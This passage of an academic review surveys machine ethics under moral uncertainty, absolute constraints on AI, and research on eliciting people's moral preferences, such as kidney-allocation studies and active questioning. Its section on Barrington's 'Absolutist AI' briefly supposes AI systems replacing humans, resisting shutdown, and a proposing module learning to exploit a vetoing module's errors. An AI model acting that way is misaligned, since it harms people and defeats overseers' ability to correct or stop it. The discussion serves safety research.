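The robot goes right because of deontology, a theory to which it gives very little credence. Deontology would still determine the robot's choice at any credence above about 1 in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that under this method a theory with any nonzero credence can dominate if its stakes are high enough, which they call fanaticism.

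One remedy they propose is to drop the most extreme scores for each act before averaging. If the robot drops up to 10% of its credence from each end, deontology disappears from the calculation and the robot goes left. The other is to choose the act with the highest median score, weighted by credence. They prove that this method is never fanatical, but it always follows a theory that has more than half the credence, however much is at stake according to the others. They consider this a serious drawback and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. Even that would let a robot ignore a 9% credence that an act is a terrible wrong.

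The robot's choice depends heavily on where the −10,000 came from. Multiplying all of deontology's scores by ten would leave its ranking of actions unchanged but give it ten times the influence. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories' scores are already on a common scale. If they aren't, the robot's choice may reflect only the units the designer picked.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had earlier tried to avoid needing a common scale by treating theories as voters in small grid versions of the trolley problem. When they gave each theory a fixed budget of votes, the theory with more credence won a single decision regardless of how many people were on the track. Adjusting each theory's scores for how widely they varied made the agent respond to the number of people and sometimes compromise. But when they added a "doomsday" act that neither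 theory would ever choose, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases. Doomsday scored far lower under utilitarianism than under deontology, which widened the range of utilitarian scores and made utilitarianism's other preferences count for less after the adjustment.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that evaluates each act in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes and searches for an act that is defensible from all of them, instead of adding up the theories' evaluations. The system lists forbidden states separately from utilities, which suits deontological theories that only classify acts as permissible or not. The designer still has to decide whether one theory's arguments take precedence over another's.

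Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's credences in moral theories should depend on the situation and even on the particular act. For instance, a robot with little time to predict consequences should rely less on utilitarianism for acts whose effects are hard to foresee. They show that such an agent can prefer an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores act X at 10 and act Y at 9, while deontology scores them 2 and 1. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y, with the rest in deontology, then X totals 2.8 and Y totals 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily undesirable. But choosing Y seems hard to defend, and adjusting the credences once for the whole decision would avoid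 the problem.

### Absolute constraints as a safeguard

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for absolute constraints on AI systems on grounds of safety, without needing to assume that deontology is true. If an AI system concludes that it ought to kill millions of innocent people, either we would want it to do so or its goals are not what we intended, and the second is far more likely. A prohibition would therefore almost always improve its behaviour.

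A second argument is that constraints could help even when a system's goal looks fine. An AI that maximises wellbeing might replace humans with beings who turn the same resources into far more happiness. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more, but a capable system might discover that this is false, or draw other dangerous conclusions from it. A duty not to replace humans would not depend on the system believing something false. Barrington adds that a prohibition could stop a learning agent from trying a disastrous act even once. It could also make an agent easier to shut down, since an agent that prefers to keep running could still have a duty not to interfere with its shutdown button.

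He also changes his earlier decision rule so that the agent rounds each act's expected violations to the nearest multiple of some number, chooses the act with the lowest result, and breaks ties by expected value. If the hospital rounds to the nearest 0.05, a 2% chance that giving A the kidney breaks a promise rounds to zero, so A gets it. A 30% chance stays at 0.3, so B gets it. If the hospital has promised the kidney to both patients, giving it to either breaks one promise, and the tie goes to A. Filtered Maximization permitted no act in that case. The new rule still has the abrupt change, because a 2.4% risk rounds to zero while a 2.6% risk rounds to 0.05.

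Training such an agent would mean penalising it for taking risks even when they turn out well. In Barrington's example, the agent loses reward for prescribing a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. In another design, one module proposes acts to maximise reward and a second vetoes those that are too likely to violate a constraint.

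Some AI researchers expect advanced agents to learn to maximise expected value, because any other way of choosing can leave them worse off by their own standards. They would then gradually lose the constraint. Barrington replies that under his training method a violation lowers the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to drop the constraint. This seems right as long as the training signal detects violations.

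The more serious objection concerns that condition. Barrington himself warns that an AI forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves. A veto has the same weakness, because the first module earns reward for any proposal that gets through, including a dangerous one that the second module wrongly approves. Training may therefore teach the first module to find the second's mistakes. Barrington accepts that designers must still specify the duties precisely and reliably train the AI to follow them. It may be easier to describe a few terrible acts than everything people value, but his paper offers only arguments and a formal model, with no experiments.

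### Language models in games

Some experiments have trained moral preferences into language models, mostly in simple games. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues trained language-model agents with separate utilitarian and deontological rewards, and the agents applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the training was long and the new games were close to the old ones, so it is hard to tell whether the agents learned anything general. The training also targeted the agents' choices rather than their reasoning, which makes it hard to know why they followed a rule.

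*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a related method. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They calculated these choices once for a self-interested utility function and once for a moral one. The moral function gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This weight works like a finite penalty, not an absolute constraint.

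*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested how language models behave in simulated repeated games when moral behaviour conflicts with their own payoffs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score, and Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, but no model behaved morally throughout. The models often behaved immorally in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponents behaved badly. A preference for cooperating might reasonably weaken in those conditions, but a constraint against cheating would have to hold even when cheating gave a higher payoff. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and agents may behave differently in real use than in simulated games.

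## Do people's moral judgments follow weights, rules or forbidden trade-offs?

Researchers have to infer people's utility functions and constraints from what people choose and how they explain their choices, whereas a designer can look up the ones she gave an artificial agent. The simplest hypothesis is that people give each feature of a case a weight and add up the results.

### Weights that depend on other features

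Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued against the same idea, taken as a claim about morality itself. He objected to a popular way of arguing, in which philosophers test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels, for example, compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

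Other pairs suggest the opposite. In one of Kagan's, Ludwig sees Sylvia drowning but doesn't rescue her, because the rocks would damage his boat. In the matching case, Ludwig's boat is about to hit Sylvia, and he doesn't change course because he would have to steer onto the rocks. Here the difference between killing and letting die seems to matter a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if both pairs are equally good tests, they prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't. The argument from such pairs assumes that a feature adds the same amount to the moral status of every act, but features might instead multiply or combine in some other way.

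Suppose a death scores −10, killing someone instead of letting them die doubles that score, and self-defence multiplies it by zero. Killing an innocent person then scores −20 and letting them die scores −10, while killing an attacker and letting the attacker die both score 0. Killing always doubles the score, but this makes a difference only for the innocent person, because doubling 0 still gives 0.

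Choice data can test whether people judge by adding up weighted features. If they do, a feature that two patients share can't affect which of them ranks higher. Two of the people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* thought that a patient's children should count only when the children, or the patient, are young. Someone with that view might choose a 35-year-old parent over a childless 35-year-old who would gain five more years of life, but choose the childless patient if both were 70. No additive score for age, children and years gained fits both choices, because having children would have to count for more than five years of life in the first and less in the second.

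A modeller can fit both answers by adding "has children and is young" as a new feature, so additivity may not be a real assumption. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers this suspicion, since we may care only about the value of the whole and be free to choose values for the parts that add up to it. He concludes that additivity is a significant assumption only when the parts can exist independently, as a tabletop can exist without the table.

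A model with five yes-or-no features needs five weights if the features add up separately, but 31 if every combination can have its own weight. Those 31 weights could reproduce any scoring of the 32 possible kinds of patient, so a good fit would not be evidence of how the person combines the features.

### How well weights predict

Models that compare values predict moral choices well. In 2016 the psychologists Dale Cohen and Minwoo Ahn proposed a "subjective utilitarian" theory, which holds that people facing a dilemma try to save whatever has more personal value to them. They estimated the personal values of 104 items in one experiment and used them to predict judgments in four others. The overlap between the values of the competing items accounted for more than 90% of the variance in choices and response times. On their theory, a dilemma is hard because the two items have similar value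 to the person, not because emotion conflicts with reason.

This is impressive, but "personal value" can include a good deal of deontology. A mother may give her own child a very high value partly because she has a duty to him. A model that compares only the things at stake also cannot represent constraints on how someone may save them.

Simple weights also predict people's choices about kidney allocation well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used data from two earlier studies in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The first had 15 participants, who saw each patient's dependents, expected decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. The second had 40, who saw elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, weekly work hours and obesity. After cleaning,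 there were more than 300 answers per person on average. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the other 30%. A standard linear model predicted 90% of the test answers in the first study and 89% in the second.

### What people say they are doing

People describe a less tidy process when they explain their choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports 2024 interviews in which researchers asked twenty members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. Each participant then discussed three pairs of patients, the first built from features that the participant had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from earlier research in which many people had changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on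 one of these shared pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

When the researchers described five ways of deciding, including going with one's gut and writing if-then rules, many participants said adding up weighted features was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more, but couldn't give precise weights. But the reasons they gave for their actual choices often didn't fit a weighted sum. Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. One treated one dependent the same as two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Eight settled at least one hard choice on a single feature, and four gave each patient points.

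Several described a ranking of features. For one participant, years of life came first, and the number of dependents mattered only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and compare three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X and Y are close in years, so X beats Y on dependents, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z are eight years apart, so Z beats X on years. No utility function can represent this cycle, although each step applies a sensible rule. The participant answered only three comparisons, so we don't know whether their real choices would ever form such a cycle.

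Another participant ranked waiting time highly but would set it aside for someone with only a year to live. That resembles a threshold constraint, but most of these rules seem to be ways of making a hard decision manageable. Putting years of life first is a view about which patient to help, and doesn't imply that helping the other one would wrong anybody.

Some answers were closer to deontology. Several participants wanted to give lower priority to patients who had behaved badly in the past, and many worried that using certain features would be unfair. Almost all said without being asked that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part. A linear model would give these features a weight of zero, the same as a feature that someone has never cared about. Yet a person may feel drawn to a feature and think she must not act on it. Some participants distrusted their own reactions,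 for instance when having children made them favour patients with dependents, so they hoped an AI would be more objective. If such a person managed to ignore dependents, her choices would look the same as those of someone who had never been inclined to favour those patients.

Interviews have weaknesses too. Participants sometimes confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four changed an opinion during the interview, including one who said that working hours shouldn't matter and then used them as a sign of quality of life. The researchers couldn't check whether the reasons people gave were the actual reasons for their decisions.

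### Models built from simple rules

Cousins and colleagues tried to build such rules into a model that could learn from choices. The model first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then combines the edited features. In its basic form, the probability of choosing patient x over patient y is

Pr(x over y) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)]), summed over the features i

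Each hᵢ is a curve that gives every value of feature i a score, and σ turns the difference between the patients' total scores into a probability. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. A jump in a curve represents a threshold. In an extended version, the value of one feature can change the curves for the others, which allows some of the interactions that Kagan had in mind.

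They derive the formula from axioms about choice:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z determine the probability of choosing x over z.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient who would produce that probability.
- The effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effect of changing each one alone.

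With a countable set of alternatives, the first axiom is enough to write any pattern of choices as some function of a difference in scores, but that function need not be a utility function. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock could score 1, paper 2 and scissors 4, with the higher score winning if the difference is 1 or 2 and the lower score winning if it is 3. Paper then beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, as in the game, even though the scores don't measure anything.

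Under the second and third axioms, the alternative with the higher score is more likely to be chosen in every comparison, so anyone who satisfies the first three axioms has a utility function plus some randomness. These axioms also rule out the cycle of X, Y and Z, and they don't allow any alternative to be chosen with a probability of exactly 1. The formula can therefore only approximate someone who would never choose a forbidden alternative. Cousins and colleagues present the axioms as describing how people would ideally decide, and accept that real decisions sometimes depart from them.

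To test whether the method could detect rules, they also simulated five decision-makers who used thresholds, strict rankings of features or simple counts of the features favouring each patient. The table gives the average percentage of test answers that each model predicted.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
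| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Rule-based, trained on probabilities | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Rule-based, trained on yes-or-no answers | 90 | 89 | 89 |

The rule-based models beat the linear one by four points on the simulated decision-makers but by at most one point on real people, whose individual results had a standard deviation of about six points. Real people may use such rules less often than the simulated ones, but the questions also gave little opportunity to detect them. In the first study, no patient had more than two dependents. Someone who cared only whether a patient had any dependents and someone who counted them would therefore differ only when one patient had a single dependent or both had some.

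For one participant in the first study, the rule-based model was right 78% of the time, the linear model 76% and the decision tree 70%. The first two figures are too close to show which model is better. But the fitted curves suggest that having one dependent instead of none mattered far more to this participant than having two instead of one, and that years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The linear model captured neither pattern. It would count six dependents three times as much as two, while a threshold rule would count them the same.

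Neither model can show whether these participants have moral constraints. Both patients in every pair were eligible for the kidney, nobody had promised it to either, and choosing one never meant doing something forbidden to the other. To find constraints, researchers have to offer people trade-offs they might refuse.

### Trade-offs that people refuse

Psychologists call a value protected if someone says she would not trade it for anything, especially money. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed that such values come from deontological rules about action. If so, people with a protected value should care about their own part in a transaction, not only its results. They should also care less about quantity, so that destroying one species to make money seems about as wrong as destroying several. Across five experiments, refusal to trade tended to go together with these attitudes,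 and with anger at being asked.

A very large weight would explain why people refuse the trade-off, but not why they are indifferent to quantity, since two extinctions would then count twice as much as one. Even so, these people may not have absolute constraints, because someone who says "never" may not have been thinking of extreme cases. Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that people often set aside protected values when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit.

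Caspar Chorus and his colleagues looked for the same reluctance in choice data. In a 2018 study, they added a penalty for taboo trade-offs to a standard linear model:

U = Σ wᵢxᵢ − τ · T

T is 1 if choosing the alternative means making a taboo trade-off, such as accepting more deaths in return for money, and 0 otherwise. They estimated τ from people's choices about transport policy and found a substantial aversion to such trade-offs.

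An invented example shows how τ differs from a heavier weight on deaths. Each road death subtracts 1 point, and causing any deaths at all subtracts a further τ = 6 once. A tax cut worth 5 points that causes one death scores 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, so the person rejects it. A cut worth 20 points that causes ten deaths scores 20 − 10 − 6 = 4, so she accepts it. Without τ, no single weight on deaths could explain both choices, because rejecting the first cut requires a weight above 5 points per death and accepting the second requires one below 2.

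The same answers could come from someone for whom the first death matters much more than each later one. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking about a policy that causes one more death but prevents many serious injuries. Someone who gives the first death extra weight would still mind it just as much, but the taboo penalty would no longer apply because the policy doesn't trade lives for money. Even if the answers point to a taboo, τ is a finite penalty, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

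### Choices that may have no effect

The economists Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger separate the two kinds of motive in another way. They vary the probability that a person's decision has any consequence. With probability q, her choice takes effect. Otherwise something happens that doesn't depend on what she chose. If she cares only about outcomes, the difference in expected utility between choosing x and choosing y is

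q × [u(x) − u(y)]

Lowering q makes this difference smaller but can't change its sign, so she should make the same choice whether q is 1 or 0.01.

Suppose a member of the hospital's committee has to vote on whether to give A the kidney that the hospital promised to B. As before, A would gain 20 years and B would gain 5. The member gives each life-year one point and subtracts 6 points for voting to break a promise, whether or not her vote takes effect. If q is the probability that it takes effect, she votes for A when 15q is greater than 6, or q is above 0.4. She votes to break the promise if her vote is certain to count. If it has a 10% chance of counting, she votes to keep the promise, because voting for A would add only 1.5 life-years on average.

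A member with an absolute rule against voting to break promises would vote for B at every q, and so would an outcome-maximiser who thought it better for B to get the kidney. The test can't distinguish these two people, so it detects deontological motives only when someone mixes them with a concern for results. Chen and Schonger ran experiments of this kind on decisions about whether to be generous with money, and they report evidence of such mixed motives.

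A choice can change with q for reasons other than a sense of duty. A person may enjoy thinking of herself as generous, and when q is low she can choose to give money away and will probably still keep it. Or she may care about the other person's chances. If she thinks a stranger should get $2 on average, and he gets nothing when her decision doesn't count, she will give $2 when q is 1 and $5 when q is 0.4. In all these cases she cares about something besides the final outcome, which refutes a model that includes only final outcomes. A utility function that also counts the act of voting to break a promise would pass the test, since the committee member above is maximising one.

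### The same answers from a rule and from a weight

As with the penalty above a bound, a large enough weight can produce the same answers as strict priority. Someone answering questions like those in the first kidney study, where each feature has three levels, might always choose the patient with more dependents. If the patients have the same number of dependents, she chooses the one who would gain more decades of life, and if those are equal too, the one who drinks less. A linear model can give 9 points for each dependent, 3 for each decade and 1 for each step down in drinking. Decades and drinking together can then contribute at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, less than the 9 for one dependent. The model therefore reproduces every answer she could give, even though she never trades dependents for anything.

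The researcher could then ask about larger gains. If a childless patient would gain four decades more than a patient with one dependent, the model gives 12 points for the extra decades and 9 for the dependent, so it predicts that she will give the childless patient the kidney. If she still chooses the parent, that set of weights is wrong. But 27 points per dependent would explain all her answers so far. Some finite weight will explain any finite list of refusals, so her choices can show that the weight has a minimum size but not that it is infinite.

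Accepting a single forbidden trade doesn't prove that a person's rule isn't absolute, because the answer might be a slip. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and even the best models mispredict about a tenth of answers.

Whether a person's judgments follow a rule or a weight matters when an agent applies the model to a case with far more at stake than any she was asked about, because the two can then recommend opposite acts. It doesn't matter for predicting her answers to more questions of the same kind. Asking people for their reasons can help, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests following surveys with short interviews. Protected values often give way under questioning, so someone who says "I would never do that" may not have an absolute constraint, but the researcher can use her answer to choose which extreme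 cases to ask about.

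## Does active elicitation work when moral preferences are modelled as utilities?

Describing cases by even a few features creates far more possible questions than anyone will answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described kidney patients by five features, which allowed 5,760,000 possible comparisons between them. Participants answered 60 a day. Active elicitation tries to learn more from a small number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. It works very well when people have fixed weights and answer consistently. When they don't, its advantage over random questions can shrink, disappear or reverse.

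### Choosing the next question

Keswani and colleagues describe elicitation as a loop. In each round, a program picks a pair of cases, records which one the person prefers, and fits a new utility function to all the answers so far. After the last round, it returns the latest function. The program picks pairs at random in random questioning and uses the earlier answers to pick them in active questioning.

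Choosing each question based on earlier answers can narrow down an unknown value faster than asking at random. Suppose a researcher knows only that someone considers one dependent to be worth between 0 and 16 years on a patient's waiting time. She can ask whether one more dependent should outweigh 8 more years of waiting. If the answer is no, she asks about 4 years, and each further answer halves the range again. After ten answers, the range is about six days. If she had picked the ten waiting times at random, it would be 2.7 years on average.

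Halving also makes early mistakes more damaging. Suppose the true figure is 5 years, but the person mistakenly answers the first question by saying that a dependent outweighs 8 years. Every later question is then about a figure between 8 and 16, and the researcher's estimate ends up just above 8. Random questions would probably have included some between 5 and 8 years, and those answers would have contradicted the first. Practical methods allow for errors, but they still rely on earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

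With several features, there are many ways to choose a question, and Keswani and colleagues test two. One picks the comparison nearest the current decision boundary, where the two patients' scores would be equal. The program draws 1,000 random pairs and asks about the pair (x, y) with the smallest value of

|w · (x − y)|

where w holds the weights fitted so far. If those weights are 4 for a dependent and 1 for a year of waiting, it might ask about one dependent against four years. Either answer rules out many of the weights that were still possible.

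The other method is Bayesian. It keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions u and picks the question q with the greatest expected information:

I(q) = H(answer to q | answers so far) − average over u of H(answer to q | u)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain result. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the person's utility function given, because people sometimes answer close calls inconsistently.

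Suppose two utility functions are equally probable. On one question, the first function gives patient A a 90% chance of being chosen and the second gives A a 10% chance. Averaged over the two functions, A's chance is 50%, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Under either function alone, the uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits, so the answer should provide an average of 0.53 bits of information about which function is correct. On another question, both functions give A a 50% chance. That answer is equally hard to predict, but it provides no information about which function is correct. A program that chooses questions only by how uncertain their answers are may be as likely to ask the second question as the first.

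Methods that remove as many candidate functions as possible, without accounting for noise, can have the same weakness. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) cites earlier work by Erdem Bıyık and colleagues in which information-based questions led to faster learning than such a method and were easier to answer.

### Simulated people who break the assumptions

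Keswani and colleagues compared both methods with asking random questions, using 50 simulated people for each setting. Most had linear utility functions with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. There were 3 to 15 features, usually scored from 1 to 10, and each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions. The program then predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. It always fitted the same kind of linear model, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of questions.

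When the simulated people had stable linear preferences and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every case. Keswani and colleagues then broke one assumption at a time. They graph the accuracies without giving exact figures, so the table describes the pattern.

| Simulated person | Active compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Stable, linear, no errors | Both methods better |
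| Drops all but her most important feature after 10 questions; 5 features | Bayesian method better again within about 10 questions; boundary method recovers more slowly |
| Does the same after 20 or 30 questions; 10 features | Both similar or worse for the rest of the 50 questions |
| Switches to unrelated weights; 10 features | Both similar or worse after the switch |
| Uses a decision tree; few features | Both similar or worse |
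| Uses a decision tree; many features | Bayesian method slightly better after 30 questions |
| Uses a few interactions between features | Both can be better after 30 questions |
| Uses many features the program can't see | Little difference |
| Noise in her answers | Bayesian method better; boundary method better only when the noise is small |
| Noise in her weights | Little difference unless the noise is small |

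### Changing one's mind halfway

Some of the simulated people simplified their preferences partway through, keeping only their most important feature or one picked at random. Others began with one feature and later used them all, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, active questioning always did better than random questions. Afterwards, it recovered best when the change was small, came early, or involved few features. For instance, when people kept four features instead of one, or went from using four to using them all, both active methods recovered well and beat random questions.

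Keswani and colleagues attribute the poor recoveries to the way active methods build on earlier answers. All three methods fitted the old answers along with the new ones, so random questioning was affected too. But the active methods also used the old answers to choose their questions. Their early questions may have made recovery harder by estimating the old weights more precisely, so that more new evidence was needed to change them.

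How serious this is depends partly on when people's preferences change. According to the psychological research that Keswani and colleagues cite, people often form their preferences in an unfamiliar setting while making their first few decisions. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation may therefore have stable preferences after ten questions, which is the easier case for the Bayesian method. The paper suggests that a researcher could also discard the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. But if someone's moral outlook really changes after thirty questions, the researcher has to notice the change before she can correct for it, and a program that treats every contradiction as noise won't detect it.

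### Fitting a line to a rule

A linear model is misspecified for someone who decides by if-then rules, because no choice of weights matches her decisions. Keswani and colleagues simulated such people with shallow decision trees that split patients at random values of random features. They also simulated people for whom one feature changed the importance of another, and people who used features that were not recorded in the program.

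Well-chosen questions don't help much here, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone gives 10 points to any patient with dependents, however many there are, and 1 point for each year of life gained. A program that fits a linear model to her answers has so far settled on 5 points per dependent. It looks for close calls, so it asks her to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none who would gain 5 more years of life. She chooses the patient with the dependent, by 10 points to 5. It then asks about three dependents against one dependent and 10 more years. She chooses the extra years, by 20 points to 10, because extra dependents add no points. The first answer raises the program's weight on dependents and the second lowers it. Neither question was a close call for her, and more questions like these would only produce more contradictions.

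At best, then, the program finds the linear function that fits her answers least badly. Another linear function might better predict her answers to ordinary cases, because the program fitted its weights to an unusual set of questions that it had selected. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier machine learning research in which data gathered this way suited the model used to select it but worked less well for other models. Researchers who want to try several kinds of model on the same answers should probably ask some random questions as well. Those questions would also show how well the model predicts cases it wasn't used to select.

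The simulated trees may exaggerate the problem for everyday questions. In the kidney studies described in the previous section, linear models predicted about nine in ten of real people's answers, so a linear model probably fits most people better than it fits someone who follows a random tree. People who refuse a trade-off altogether are harder cases, and a program that assumes a linear model might take a long time to detect the refusal.

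### Noise in the answer and noise in the weights

People also give inconsistent answers without changing their minds for good. Keswani and colleagues model this in two ways. With response noise, the person has fixed weights w but makes a random error ε when she compares the totals. She chooses x over y when

w · (x − y) + ε > 0

With preference noise, her weights themselves vary from one question to the next, by a random amount e:

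(w + e) · (x − y) > 0

The Bayesian method coped well with response noise. When the standard deviation of the error, σ, was 2, it did better than random questioning after only 20 questions. At almost every level of preference noise, neither active method did better than random questioning, and all three methods had trouble learning the weights when σ was above 1. When the noise faded as the person answered more questions, active questioning gained a clearer advantage under response noise, but under preference noise it still helped only if the noise was small.

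The formulas suggest a reason. Suppose we double every difference between the two patients, so that a question about one dependent against five years becomes one about two dependents against ten years. Under response noise, the gap between their scores doubles but the error stays the same, so the person answers more reliably, and a program can get better information by choosing patients who differ a lot. Under preference noise, the error doubles too, so the person is as unreliable as before. The boundary method probably performs poorly under response noise because it favours pairs with nearly equal scores, where a random error can easily reverse the answer.

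However, the two results are not a fair comparison at equal σ. In the preference-noise model, each weight varies by σ divided by the square root of the number of features. If patients' features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, two patients typically differ by about 4 on each feature, and the variation in the total score comes to about 4σ, four times the error in the response-noise model. Some of the difference between the results may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than the kind.

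### The same questions on ten days

To measure how much real people vary, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons between kidney patients. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers expected wide agreement on three of these and disagreement on the other three. They analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

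On the easy comparisons, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time on average. They were less consistent on the controversial ones. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years, had two elderly dependents, had waited 5 years and could work 10 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited 7 years and could work 30 hours a week, but was overweight. Participants departed from their usual choice between these two about 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an average of 10–18% for controversial comparisons, though its tables show about 10–14% for the four that really divided people. Individuals ranged from perfect consistency to an even split, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six comparisons.

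A figure of 14% is larger than it may sound, because even someone who tossed a coin twenty times would depart from her more common result only about 41% of the time. If a person makes her usual choice 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time. A researcher who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is the person's usual one.

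Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one comparison. When a pop-up asked them to confirm an answer, they went back less than 2% of the time. Their answers varied most when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. On the controversial comparisons, the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43 with consistency. This is a problem for a method that looks for close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a researcher learns most about where someone draws the line from the hardest questions, which people answer least reliably.

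They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and checked how often two models agreed across all possible comparisons. The figures below are average percentages for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81 | 80 |
| Different people | 75 | 73 |
| Simulated person who always follows the same ranked rules | 88 | 89 |

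Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between real people and the simulated one as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. In the paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues likewise report that many participants' weights shifted between sessions. But the simulated person was perfectly consistent, so the gap of seven to nine points could also come from ordinary noise in real people's answers to close calls. Sixty answers are also too few to determine a model precisely, since even the simulated person reached only 88–89% agreement.

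People also appear to agree with themselves only about six points more than they agree with strangers. This probably understates the difference, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data, and so should have been more precise.

These results fit both response noise and preference noise, because close calls would be less stable under either. The difference matters for the choice of method. Doubling the differences between the patients, as above, would help to separate the two if people's preferences are roughly linear. If answers became steadier, a Bayesian program could work around much of the noise. If they didn't, the simulations suggest that random questions would do about as well.

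### Letting people say they can't decide

Some of the inconsistency may come from making people choose when they have no settled view. Six of the twenty people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* said they were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their judgments. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying a choice was hard, and found at least one in 18 of the 20.

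They distinguish two ways of being undecided. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1 and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The first total is the sum of the weighted differences between patients A and B, regardless of which patient each difference favours. The second is the sum of the weighted differences that favour A minus the sum of those that favour B. If the first total is below a set threshold, the patients differ little in ways that matter to the person, and she is indifferent. If the first total is large but the second is small relative to it, she is conflicted.

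Suppose years of life and dependents each have a weight of 0.5, and patient A is ahead by 0.8 on years while patient B is ahead by 0.7 on dependents. The weighted leads add up to 0.75 and differ by 0.05, so with both thresholds at 0.25 the decision-maker is conflicted. If the leads were 0.1 and 0.05, the weighted leads would add up to only 0.075 and she would be indifferent. An ordinary utility model gives the patients nearly equal scores in both cases, so it can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

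Flanigan and Si simulated a Bayesian active program that assumed ordinary noisy answers, but the simulated people handled indecision differently. Some tossed a coin, some went by the most important feature that separated the patients, and some chose the patient most like themselves. The resulting errors in the weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error. Choices based on those weights were still good on average, losing only 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical decision even with the bias towards similar patients. In the worst single decision, however, the loss reached 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake.

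Allowing people to report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always had to choose and 0.34 when the program discarded the questions they couldn't answer. A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate ones for conflict and indifference. A report of indecision is useful because it shows that the person is close to the boundary, while a forced choice shows only which side she chose.

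These simulations don't compare active questioning with random questioning, so they show how to improve it but not whether it is worth using. They also assume that people report indecision fairly accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to save themselves effort.

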